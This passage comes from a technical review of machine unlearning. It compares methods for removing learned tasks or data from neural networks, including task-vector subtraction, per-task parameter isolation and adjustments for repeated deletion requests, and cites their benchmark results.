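The standard test uses CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) made CLIP forget each of eight sets of pictures separately, including car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs. For each set, they looked for the largest drop in accuracy that kept at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet. In the smallest of three models, average accuracy on the forgotten set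 fell from 48.4% to 24.0%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.7%.

ImageNet is the only control, so the test doesn't measure what happens to the other seven sets. Two of the eight consist of digits, one handwritten and one from house numbers. Subtracting one may well damage the other, and the ImageNet score would not reveal it.

### When other tasks stay the same

Negation leaves other tasks untouched if the model satisfies a condition called weight disentanglement. For a single subtracted task, the condition is

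f(x; θ₀ − ατ) = f(x; θ₀) for every input x outside the task

where f is the model's output. The full definition, which *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) also uses, covers several task vectors at once. On each task's inputs, only that task's own vector may affect the output.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure interference between two task vectors by counting how often a model's predicted class changes when the second vector is added to the first. For CLIP, this error was small near the original weights but grew once both vectors had a scale above 1. The ability to combine task vectors without interference seems to come from pre-training. When they trained networks from random weights on each of the eight tasks, accuracy averaged 48.5%, but adding all eight task vectors to the random weights gave 5.5%, about the same as no training.

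Ordinary task vectors meet the condition only approximately, partly because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so two changes can interact. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore trained a linearised version of CLIP:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

Subtracting the resulting vectors lowered accuracy on the forgotten sets to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary vectors, at almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

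In a linearised model, the effects of different task vectors add up, but each vector can still change the model's outputs on other tasks' inputs. Suppose the task vector τ is (1, 0) and the gradient of the output for a picture from another task is (0.3, 1). Subtracting τ changes that output by −0.3. The change would be zero only if τ were perpendicular to the gradient, and linearising the model doesn't ensure that.

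Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, conclude that both kinds of task vector have side effects on retained data. Instead of a straight line, they follow a curve from the original model θₒ to a model θₚ that another unlearning method has produced:

(1 − t)²θₒ + 2t(1 − t)θ_c + t²θₚ

Training updates only θ_c, which bends the curve, using a retain loss and a forgetting loss at random points along it. Each value of t between 0 and 1 gives a different model, so a developer can choose stronger or weaker removal without further training.

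Other researchers keep the subtraction but try to build more localised task vectors. For instance, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) restricts training to a sparse set of weights. Whether subtraction works also depends on how the tasks relate. *When is task vector provably effective for model editing* proves, in a simplified Transformer setting, that subtracting a task's vector can unlearn that task when the other tasks are irrelevant to it.

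### Changes that recur across training runs

The result of negation also depends on how the engineer trained the copy. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025) found that accuracy on the forgotten set varied by up to 15 percentage points with training settings such as the learning rate. Developers usually train many copies and keep the best one, but the NegMerge method uses all of them, typically 10 to 30.

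NegMerge compares the task vectors weight by weight. If all the entries for a weight have the same sign, it averages them. Otherwise, it sets the merged entry to zero. With three copies, entries of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 become 0.05, but entries of 0.08, −0.02 and 0.03 become 0. The engineer then subtracts the merged vector as usual. Kim and colleagues reason that changes shared by every run come from the forget set, while changes that vary in sign come from the training settings.

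An ablation on car models supports this reasoning. Subtracting the plain average of all the vectors lowered accuracy on cars to 31.7%. Using only the weights with consistent signs lowered it to 27.4%, and using only the weights with inconsistent signs lowered it to 40.2%. ImageNet accuracy was about 60% in each case. The merged vector changed less than 10% of the weights.

Kim and colleagues also added the vectors to CLIP instead of subtracting them, which shows how much each one disturbs other knowledge. The best single vector for cars raised accuracy on cars to 86.6% but cut ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 52.7%. With NegMerge's vector, accuracy was 87.1% on cars and 61.7% on ImageNet.

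NegMerge improves forgetting modestly. Across all eight sets, it lowered average accuracy to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector. Linearising the model made a much larger difference, lowering accuracy to 8.0% with NegMerge and 8.9% with the best single vector. Kim and colleagues report that forgetting improves as more vectors agree, but most of the improvement came from the first ten. On cars, accuracy was 30.5% with five vectors, 26.6% with ten and 27.4% with thirty.

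### Finding the forget component

Task vectors for negation come from extra training on the forget set, and nothing in that training protects performance on the retain set. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) avoids the extra training. It treats the weight change from the original training as a mixture of what the model learned from the forget set and from the retain set, then tries to separate the two.

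Let τₘ be the trained weights of a layer minus its starting weights. (Unmerge uses zero as the starting weights if the model was trained from scratch.) Each gradient step changes a layer's weights along the inputs that the layer received, so the forget set's inputs suggest which parts of the weights it changed. Unmerge passes the forget set and the retain set through the model and finds the main directions of each set's inputs at each layer. These directions form the columns of two matrices, Q_F for the forget set and Q_R for the retain set.

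One version uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the forget set's inputs vary most. Others use concept activation vectors (CAVs), which come from simple classifiers trained to tell groups of forget-set inputs from retained ones. CAV directions overlap less with the retained data, because PCA also captures variation that both sets share.

Unmerge then looks for a forget component of the form τ_F = BQ_Fᵀ that minimises

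‖(τₘ − τ_F)P_F‖² + λ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

Here P_F and P_R project onto the forget and retain directions. The first term is small when τ_F accounts for most of the layer's learned response to the forget directions. The second penalises any effect on the retain directions, and the third keeps the component small. The solution is

B = τₘQ_F((1 + γ)I + λCCᵀ)⁻¹, where C = Q_FᵀQ_R

C measures the overlap between the two sets of directions. The engineer subtracts ατ_F from the layer's weights.

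With one forget direction and one retain direction, C is a single number σ, the cosine of the angle between them. The solution keeps a share

1/(1 + γ + λσ²)

of the layer's learned response along the forget direction. Suppose that response is 2, and take λ = 5 and γ = 0.5, which Tang and colleagues used for pre-trained image classifiers, with α = 1.5.

| | Overlap 0 | Overlap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
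| Share kept in τ_F | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Response along forget direction after subtraction | 0 | 1.46 |
| Change along retain direction | 0 | 0.49 |
| Change along retain direction if the whole response were removed | 0 | 1.80 |

When the directions are perpendicular, the subtraction removes the entire learned response and leaves the retain direction unchanged. At an overlap of 0.9, it removes only 27% of the response, because the penalty can't separate directions that nearly coincide. Removing less avoids most of the damage to the retained data.

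The image experiments only approximate the solution to this formula, taking 100 small optimisation steps towards it and then stopping. At the same settings, the exact solution had no effect in the PCA versions. With settings chosen for it, the exact solution did about as well as the approximation or better in five of six cases, but it failed in the sixth, which used PCA on a network trained from scratch.

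Overlap also depends on depth. Tang and colleagues found that it fell from 0.8–1.0 in the early layers of their image classifier to 0.4–0.6 in the last block. They therefore edited only the later layers, which improved accuracy on retained and new images by 2 to 5 points compared with editing every layer. This fits Wybitul and colleagues' finding that less entangled models usually suffer less damage.

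### Tests on images and text

Tang and colleagues removed groups of five related classes (trees, aquatic mammals and vehicles) from CIFAR-100. They scored each method with tug-of-war, which compares its accuracy with a retrained model's on forgotten, retained and new images. The score is the product of 1 minus each of the three accuracy gaps, so a perfect match scores 1. For example, gaps of 0.11, 0.18 and 1.21 percentage points give 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.988, or about 0.985.

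The table gives averages over the three groups for a pre-trained network. Hard projection is an earlier method that also finds forget and retain directions, but it removes the part of the forget directions that they share with the retain directions instead of penalising it.

| Method | Forgotten (%) | Retained (%) | New images (%) | Tug-of-war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 1 |
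| Negated task vector | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 | 0.858 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 95.8 | 73.5 | 0.860 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.3 | 96.6 | 73.8 | 0.899 |
| SalUn | 6.1 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 0.937 |
| Hard projection | 0.3 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 0.962 |
| Unmerge (PCA) | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 0.985 |

Unmerge took 8 seconds, and SalUn took 112. NegMerge may do better with more task vectors, because Tang and colleagues gave it only three.

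Most of Unmerge's advantage comes from the retain penalty. Removing trees using only the first term of the objective gave a best tug-of-war score of 0.48. Adding the retain penalty raised it to 0.984, and the size penalty added almost nothing.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the test was to remove ten classes of dogs and cats. With a pre-trained network, Unmerge scored up to 0.990, and the best other method scored 0.888. With a network trained from scratch, a CAV version of Unmerge with one direction per forgotten class scored 0.915, ahead of every other method, but the PCA version cut accuracy on retained images to 83.7%.

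These scores overstate how much any of the methods removed. Tang and colleagues report that blocking the unedited model's outputs for the forgotten classes matches retraining on tug-of-war and membership inference. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features could still recognise the forgotten classes after every approximate method they tested, including Unmerge. The scores therefore can't show whether a method removed the knowledge or only kept it from affecting the output.

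A smaller experiment tried to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 20 of TOFU's fictional authors. Using PCA, as in the image tests, produced forget and retain directions that overlapped by about 0.9, and the model lost the answers it was meant to keep along with those it was meant to forget. Tang and colleagues fixed this by first removing the top 1,024 retain directions from the forget data.

| Model | Forget quality | General performance | Probability of forgotten answers |
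|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 | 0.95 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0.650 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.094 | 0.633 | 0.04 |
| Unmerge | 0.131 | 0.630 | 0.20 |

Forget quality is a p-value, and both methods score above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test detects no difference between either one and the retrained model. The gap between 0.094 and 0.131 is therefore not good evidence that Unmerge forgets better. Tang and colleagues also tuned Unmerge lightly using the retrained model, but ran RMU at its default settings.

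The edit needed an α of 64, far above the 0.5 to 2.5 that worked for images. The remaining directions carried only a small part of the original training change, and multiplying that part by 64 went well beyond undoing it. In this case, Unmerge suppressed the model's responses about the authors more than it subtracted what the model had learned about them.

### What can't be subtracted

Unmerge can remove only what the forgotten examples have in common and the retained examples lack. Before editing, it estimates whether a request qualifies with a separability score:

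S = (share of forget variation that Q_F captures) × (1 − average overlap with Q_R)

For the tree classes in a network trained from scratch, S was 0.438 × (1 − 0.611), or 0.17. For 2,500 images drawn at random from all 100 classes, S was 0.421 × (1 − 0.832), or 0.07.

The random images did prove impossible to subtract selectively. A retrained model classified 75% of them correctly, but a model edited with PCA-based Unmerge still classified 99.6% correctly. Stronger edits lowered accuracy on both the forgotten and the retained images. In a pre-trained network, matching the retrained model on the forgotten images lowered accuracy on the retained ones by 13 points.

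The score is a rough guide. Dogs and cats in Tiny ImageNet scored only 0.09, close to the score for the random CIFAR-100 images, yet a CAV version removed them well. Tang and colleagues recommend dividing S by the score of an equally large random set from the same data. The trees then score 2.4, but this ratio fails on Llama, where directions that couldn't separate the authors scored between 2.8 and 3.4.

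A high score also doesn't mean the method removes the right thing. When Tang and colleagues used Unmerge to forget a random half of the tree images and keep the rest, S was again 0.17. The table shows accuracy for a network trained from scratch.

| Model | Removed half (%) | Kept half (%) | New tree images (%) | Other new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
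| Retrained | 70.6 | 99.9 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
| SalUn | 87.4 | 99.4 | 68.4 | 77.6 |
| Unmerge (PCA) | 72.1 | 72.4 | 45.8 | 76.7 |

Unmerge matched the retrained model on the removed half of the tree images by making the model worse at trees in general. This is severe instance-level interference, yet Unmerge's tug-of-war score was 0.97 because the kept tree images are only 2.6% of the retain set. SalUn protected the kept half but forgot too little, and a membership attack could identify the forgotten images more easily than it could with a retrained model.

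The boundary may not apply to every kind of subtraction. Kim and colleagues used NegMerge to remove a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was then 96.6% on the forgotten images and 99.2% on the retained ones, compared with 94.8% and 100% after retraining. NegMerge's task vectors come from training on the forgotten images, so they may capture details of individual images that Unmerge's shared directions miss. But compared with the retrained model, the gap between forgotten and retained accuracy was only about half as large, and accuracy on new images was 1.6 points lower.

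### Whole tasks and individual labels

Subtraction is best suited to removing a whole task when that task has its own inputs, as with CLIP's traffic signs and CIFAR-100's trees. The definition of weight disentanglement also assumes that tasks have separate inputs.

The three-task model from earlier doesn't meet this condition, because all three tasks use the same photographs and the same backbone features. If the operator tried to remove identification for everyone, the forget and retain directions would be identical, with an overlap of 1. At λ = 5 and γ = 0.5, Unmerge would shrink every direction to 15% of its learned response, so it couldn't single out identification.

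An ordinary task vector has an advantage here because it comes from training on the identification labels and can differ from a depth vector even when the photographs are the same. But subtracting it would change features that the depth head uses. A suitable test would measure depth and action on the same photographs after the subtraction, but none of these experiments does this.

Partial-task unlearning is harder still. If the woman withdraws only the identification labels on her two photographs, the features again match those for the labels she leaves in place. The request also concerns particular examples, so a method that removes what they share with similar photographs could make the model worse at identifying other people. Huang and colleagues compute a separate gradient for each kind of label, which at least provides a way to distinguish the identification labels from the others.

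## Reserving separate parameters for each task

Subtraction works poorly when two tasks use the same inputs and features, because the trained weights don't clearly separate one task from the other. A developer who expects deletion requests can give each task its own parameters during training. The developer can then remove a task by deleting or resetting its parameters, but this works only if what the model learned from the task stayed in them.

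Much of this work comes from continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another and loses access to each task's data afterwards. Retraining from scratch is then impossible, so the model has to be prepared for deletions in advance.

### A temporary copy of the model

In *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and Stone (2022) imagine a household robot that learns to help with its owner's medical treatment. After recovering, the owner wants the robot to forget the treatment without losing its other skills. In their scheme, the user marks each new task as permanent or temporary, and can later ask the robot to forget a temporary task or keep it for good.

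Their method, CLPU-DER++, teaches permanent tasks to a main network. For a temporary task, it copies the main network and trains only the copy. It also saves a few examples from each task, with the network's outputs on them, so that later training can rehearse old tasks. To forget a temporary task, it deletes the copy and the saved examples. If the user decides to keep the task, the method trains the main network to reproduce the copy's outputs and then deletes the copy. It cannot remove the task after this merger.

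If the main network never learns from a temporary task, deleting the copy is exact unlearning and can't damage anything else. The published pseudocode doesn't meet this condition. When it trains the main network on a new task, it rehearses saved examples from all current tasks, including temporary ones, so the main network would learn from data that the user may later withdraw. For the guarantee to hold, the main network must rehearse only permanent tasks.

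In one test, the method learned five tasks made from CIFAR-100 and deleted two of them. Its accuracy on the remaining tasks was 63.9%, the same as for separate networks. DER++, an ordinary continual-learning method that keeps everything in one network, scored 66.7%, so isolating the temporary tasks lowered accuracy by about three points. Starting each copy from the main network helped, since copies trained from scratch reached only 61.5%.

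Liu and colleagues also compared each model's outputs on the deleted tasks with those of models that had never learned them. For CLPU-DER++, 96% of the differences were within the normal variation between such models, compared with none for the methods for unlearning within a single network. One of those methods, the adapted DER++, was trained to give every answer equal probability on deleted tasks, but unnaturally uncertain answers can reveal that a model had once learned a task.

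CLPU-DER++ requires a full extra network for every temporary task. If every task might need deleting, this amounts to training a separate network for each.

### Sparse subnetworks in one model

*Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein, 2025) introduces PALL, a method that fits all tasks into one network of fixed size and can delete any of them. PALL assigns each task a subnetwork containing a small share of the weights in each layer. While learning a task, it trains an importance score for every weight and uses the weights with the highest scores. These can include weights trained on earlier tasks, but PALL freezes those, so learning a new task never damages an old one. After learning the task, it resets all the weights that no task uses, which removes any traces of training outside the subnetworks.

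For each task, PALL stores a mask with one bit per weight, some examples, and the model's outputs on those examples. To delete a task, it resets the weights trained for that task. Later tasks may also use some of those weights, so PALL retrains the shared ones for 50 steps on the later tasks' saved examples. Only 1% to 4% of the network's weights needed retraining. Without it, accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-100 tasks was 70.2% instead of 72.4%.

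The table gives average accuracy on the remaining tasks after three deletions, and the largest size each design could reach if it kept every task. The sizes don't include PALL's 500 to 1,000 saved images.

| Test | Accuracy, separate networks | Accuracy, PALL | Size, separate networks | Size, PALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 95.2% | 94.3% | 213 MB | 49 MB |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 73.2% | 72.4% | 813 MB | 107 MB |
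| Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks | 61.7% | 62.1% | 413 MB | 34 MB |

Each deletion lowered accuracy on the other tasks by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on average. Borrowing matters more as subnetworks get smaller. On Tiny ImageNet divided into 100 tasks, PALL scored 86.1%, compared with 83.8% for subnetworks without borrowing and 86.8% for full separate networks.

Özdenizci and colleagues describe deletion as exact because no remaining weight was trained on the deleted task's data. That claim is weaker when another task has borrowed the deleted task's weights. Suppose training on task 1 sets a weight *a* to 0.8. Task 2 borrows *a* and trains its own weight, *b*, until *a* + *b* = 1, so *b* is 0.2. When the user deletes task 1, PALL resets *a*, but *b* still reflects the old value of *a*. Retraining *a* to restore task 2's saved outputs then returns *a* to 0.8.

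A real network can restore those outputs in many other ways, and Özdenizci and colleagues found that the retrained weights differed from the old ones. But a model that had never learned task 1 would have trained *b* differently, so the result doesn't meet their own definition of exact unlearning. The problem doesn't arise when the deleted task was the last one learned, because no other task has reused its weights.

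PALL also requires a task label for each input, and it can delete only whole tasks. A network with a fixed number of weights eventually runs out of unused ones. New tasks then have to rely on borrowed weights until a deletion frees some space.

### Generating each task's weights

Another way to save memory is to generate each task's network when it is needed instead of storing it. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith, 2025) does this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Its method, UnCLe, stores one hypernetwork, H, and a list of 32 numbers for each task, called the task's embedding. Given a task's embedding, H generates a complete image classifier for that task. Each new task adds only 32 numbers to storage, and tasks can share knowledge through H.

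Training H on a new task could change the classifiers it generates for old ones. UnCLe therefore adds a penalty, K, the average squared change in the old tasks' generated weights. To forget a task with embedding e, it minimises

γ × (1/n) Σ‖H(e) − zᵢ‖² + K

where each zᵢ is a fresh sample of random noise and n is 10. The first term drives the forgotten task's classifier towards noise, while K holds the other classifiers in place. Forgetting takes at most 100 steps and needs no images from any task.

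Adhikari and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the average in the first term approaches the squared length of the generated weights plus a constant. Forgetting therefore mostly shrinks the classifier's weights towards zero, so the classifier gives every answer equal probability. UnCLe does not guarantee exact unlearning, and Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that such uniform answers could reveal a deletion.

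In tests on four datasets, final accuracy on the forgotten tasks was about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Each deletion changed accuracy on the other tasks by less than 1 point on average, compared with at least 5 points for six existing methods adapted to continual learning with saved examples. Compared with separate networks, final accuracy on the remaining tasks was similar on CIFAR-100 (62.7% vs. 63.1%) and higher on a set of five simpler tasks (94.1% vs. 85.0%).

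The main drawback is limited capacity, since H also has a fixed size. On Tiny ImageNet, a hypernetwork that never deleted anything averaged 50.5% on the tasks that UnCLe kept, compared with 55.2% for UnCLe. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that forgetting old tasks made room for new ones.

A simpler kind of deletion is to discard the task's embedding, the only part that belongs to a single task, and leave the shared hypernetwork H unchanged. On the five simpler tasks, replacing the embedding with a random one still left accuracy on the "deleted" tasks at 80.9%. On CIFAR-100 it was 20.7%. Much of the knowledge was in H.

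### When forgotten tasks return

Adhikari and colleagues also found that forgotten tasks can return when a model learns something new, which they call relapse. They gave UnCLe and the six existing methods 30 requests to learn or forget tasks from Tiny ImageNet, and tracked one task throughout. After deleting that task, the models forgot three more and then learned five new ones. While they learned the new tasks, accuracy on the deleted task rose again with every existing method except SCRUB, which had already lost almost everything. With UnCLe, accuracy on the deleted task stayed at chance or below.

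The models no longer had saved examples of the deleted task, so Adhikari and colleagues attribute its return to the new tasks, some of which resembled it. Learning to recognise similar pictures improves the shared features, and what remains of the old task's classifier can use them again. A model can therefore pass a test immediately after a deletion and fail it months later. A deleted copy in CLPU-DER++ can't recover the task this way because the copy no longer exists.

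The relapse score is the absolute difference between a task's accuracy just after its deletion and its accuracy at the end of the sequence. On CIFAR-100, UnCLe scored 0.5 and BadTeacher, an existing method, scored 23.6. However, BadTeacher's forgotten tasks ended at an average accuracy of only 14.6%, so they can't have risen by 23.6 points. Most of that score must come from accuracy that kept falling after the deletion. The same is probably true of UnCLe's worst score, 8.7 on a set of scrambled digit images, where its forgotten tasks ended at chance. The accuracy histories are therefore better evidence of relapse than the scores.

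### Steering a subject into reserved parameters

The designs so far assume that tasks arrive separately, each with its own data. A language model learns all its subjects at once from mixed text. Selective gradient masking, the method that Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement, handles this case. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed it to remove a subject from a model. The developer reserves a few parameters in every layer before training and sets them to zero afterwards. To remove biology, for example, training follows three rules:

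- Text labelled as biology passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved parameters.
- A random tenth of the other text passes through with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- The remaining text updates everything.

The last rule allows for labelling mistakes, because once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to update them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

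They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and compared it with models trained on filtered text. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss, so a higher figure means worse performance on that subject. The adjacent subjects are medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
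|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and adjacent subjects | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Filtering has negative figures for general knowledge because the filtered models were trained on other text with the computation saved. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it damaged the adjacent subjects much more than filtering out biology alone did. Some of that damage may be unavoidable if medical articles contain unlabelled biology.

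Masking doesn't formally guarantee removal, but the model's knowledge of biology did seem to be mostly absent rather than hidden. When Shilov and colleagues trained the model on biology again, it took 350 steps to match an ordinary model, the same number as the more strictly filtered model. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU took 50 steps. The researchers caution that their models were too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so the evidence comes only from losses.

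With the default settings, even the complete model was bad at biology, with a figure of 85%, probably because labelled biology text could train only a tiny part of the network. This would be a problem for a developer who wanted to keep the complete model for trusted users and release the version without biology. Looser masking and a larger reserved group improved the complete model's figure to 30%, but lowered the figure after removal from 99% to 88%.

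*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a less favourable result for a similar technique, which confined memorised text to reserved neurons. The model performed worse overall than an ordinary one even before the neurons were removed, and removing them did more harm the longer the model had trained. Confining knowledge to certain parameters doesn't stop the rest of the network from depending on them. Shilov and colleagues try to prevent this dependence by switching off the reserved parameters for some of the text.

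*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer, and the developer can switch off any subject's modules. Text on a subject always trains that subject's modules but trains the shared parameters only some of the time. In a test with children's stories, the researchers compared one GRAM model with five filtered models, each trained on a different selection of topics. Each score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would be needed to reach the same loss. GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for the filtered models. With one typical topic switched off, GRAM scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen it.

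GRAM therefore replaced five training runs with one, with slightly lower general performance (0.94 compared with 0.96). It also worked with 20 removable topics, although removal became slightly weaker as the number of topics grew. Switching off a module isn't exact unlearning, because the shared parameters still learn from the removable text.

### One adapter per task

The simplest design is to freeze the backbone and train a separate low-rank adapter for each task. Deleting an adapter doesn't change any other task. But, as Huang and colleagues point out, it leaves behind whatever the backbone learned. This can be a serious problem, as UnCLe's 80.9% accuracy after losing an embedding shows.

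An experiment on much larger language models suggests the same. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge out of models that had already learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer and trains the router to send hazardous text to them. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, while general text trains the original experts to work without the new ones. The developer then removes the new experts and uses RMU to clean up what remains.

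The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions.

| Model | Original | New experts removed | RMU alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |

After correction for guessing, between 65% and 84% of the original knowledge remained when the experts were removed. Jin and colleagues attribute this to incomplete forgetting in the original experts and to shared parameters that their method never retrained. The combined method also damaged related knowledge. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on MMLU's biology and health subjects after the combined method, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone, while scores on the other subjects differed by only a point.

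Removing the experts does make the forgetting last longer. After further training on ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 41.6% to 78.8% with RMU alone, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX. To get the REX result, the developer has to put the hazardous experts back during the training and remove them again afterwards. When the model was trained without them, the score rose to 63.0%. Anyone who downloads the public model would have to train it without those experts.

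Huang and colleagues' objection does not apply when the backbone was never trained on the task's data and stayed frozen while the adapter trained, because the backbone then contains nothing from the task. If no other adapter learned from the task either, deleting the task's adapter and output head is exact unlearning. Roland and colleagues tested a close equivalent, a base model trained only on general text, plus a separate adapter for each sensitive subject. It matched both GRAM and filtered models at keeping and removing those subjects.

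When only some of the sensitive text had labels, it was far less effective at removal than GRAM, because the unlabelled text was used to train the base model. Roland and colleagues also warn that an adapter may be too small to learn everything a model would normally learn about a subject in pre-training. If a backbone was trained on a large scrape of the web, that scrape may well contain the data someone later wants to delete, and this is hard to check.

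Storage grows slowly with the number of tasks. In the earlier example, the layer had a million weights and each adapter had 16,000, so a hundred tasks would need 1.6 million adapter weights. That is more than the layer itself but far fewer than the 100 million in a hundred full copies. Separate adapters also prevent tasks from learning from each other, although Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't always a loss.

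Separate adapters can even handle partial-task unlearning. Suppose the three-task vision model has a frozen backbone that was not trained on the ten photographs, with an adapter and a head for each task. When the woman withdraws her two identification labels, the operator deletes the identification adapter and head and trains new ones on the other eight photographs. The depth and action adapters don't change, so there is no task-level interference. If she wants her photographs removed altogether, the operator has to retrain all three adapters, but not the backbone.

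## Damage from repeated removal requests

Suppose four more people withdraw their photographs, one at a time, after the woman withdraws hers. When tasks share parameters, each removal starts from a model that earlier removals have changed, so damage can build up. A method can pass its tests after the first request and still ruin the model by the fifth. Separate adapters would prevent this buildup.

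Small losses from each removal add up, and one removal can make the next more destructive. Adhikari and colleagues found that forgotten tasks can also return when the model learns new ones.

### How one removal affects the next

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this last problem cascading degradation. Successive requests often concern similar material, such as different users' posts on one website. Removing the first user's posts can make the model partly forget the second user's. If the second user then asks for deletion and the developer repeats the procedure at full strength, the model forgets too much and loses other abilities.

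One experiment removed five groups of TOFU's invented authors one after another, using NPO with a retain loss. Before a later group was removed, the model already gave that group's correct answers a much lower probability than it had originally.

They then compared these successive removals with two alternatives, adjusting the learning rates so that forgetting was about equal. Removing each group from a fresh copy of the original model did less damage per request, and the difference grew as the requests went on. Removing all the groups requested so far in a single run also did much less damage. The first comparison doesn't prove that excessive forgetting was the cause, because an already damaged model may be more fragile. The second shows that the damage depends on how the developer carries out the removals as well as on how much the model has to forget.

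An earlier removal can enlarge a later update. In a simple yes-or-no classifier, each example's contribution to a gradient ascent step is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If an earlier removal has lowered p from 0.9 to 0.6, this factor rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the example contributes four times as much to the step.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this for two related datasets with matching labels. Removing the second dataset changes the model's outputs on that dataset more if the first has already been removed, given the same number of steps. The proof assumes that each example closely resembles its counterpart in the other dataset and has little in common with the rest. It also fixes the number of steps, so a developer who stopped early could avoid some of the extra change.

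### Adjusting the strength of each removal

Their remedy, ALKN, computes a new task vector for each request, relative to the current model, and negates it. It makes three changes to the training that produces the vector.

First, it reduces the training on material that the model has partly forgotten. It multiplies the loss on each token by

1/(1 + e^(−s(p − 1)))

where p is the token's probability before the current removal and s is 10 in the experiments. The multiplier is 0.5 when p is 1, 0.27 when p is 0.9 and only 0.007 when p is 0.5. A token that the model has half forgotten therefore has almost no effect on the task vector.

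Second, ALKN narrows the update as training proceeds, from all the parameters to 30% of them. It favours parameters that earlier requests didn't use and that should help preserve other abilities. The published formula for the second criterion appears to have a sign error. The formula favours parameters where training on the forget set also lowers the retain loss, but ALKN subtracts the changes from that training, which would raise the retain loss. Third, ALKN uses a lower learning rate for parameters that earlier requests changed substantially.

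The table shows Phi-1.5's general performance after each of five TOFU removal requests, starting from 0.524 before the first. The last column gives the overlap between the model's answers about the fifth group and the correct answers. An overlap of about 0.35 counts as sufficient forgetting.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Overlap, fifth group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
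| NPO with retain loss | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary task vector | 0.483 | 0.458 | 0.387 | 0.325 | 0.296 | 0.30 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.33 |

With NPO, the fifth request cost three times as much performance as the first, even though the researchers halved the existing methods' learning rates after each request. ALKN forgot about as much and kept 87% of the original performance. (Wuerkaixi and colleagues put the figure at over 95%, which these results don't support.)

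Removing the adjustment for partly forgotten material lowered ALKN's final score to 0.335, a bigger drop than removing either of the other components caused. The model also forgot more than necessary, with an overlap of 0.23. Both results fit the explanation that repeated removal requests cause excessive forgetting.

Closely related requests remained harder. When Llama-2-7B had to forget three Harry Potter books in turn, its score on a test of completing general text fell from 0.76 to zero under NPO with a retain loss, and to 0.56 under ALKN. When requests alternated between Harry Potter books and news articles, a removal did less damage if it followed one from the other source.

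### Going back to the original model

ALKN computes each task vector from the latest edited model. *CATA* (2026) computes every vector from the original CLIP model, so an earlier removal can't weaken the material that the next vector is meant to capture. The method stores these vectors, adds one for each new request, and combines them all into one update.

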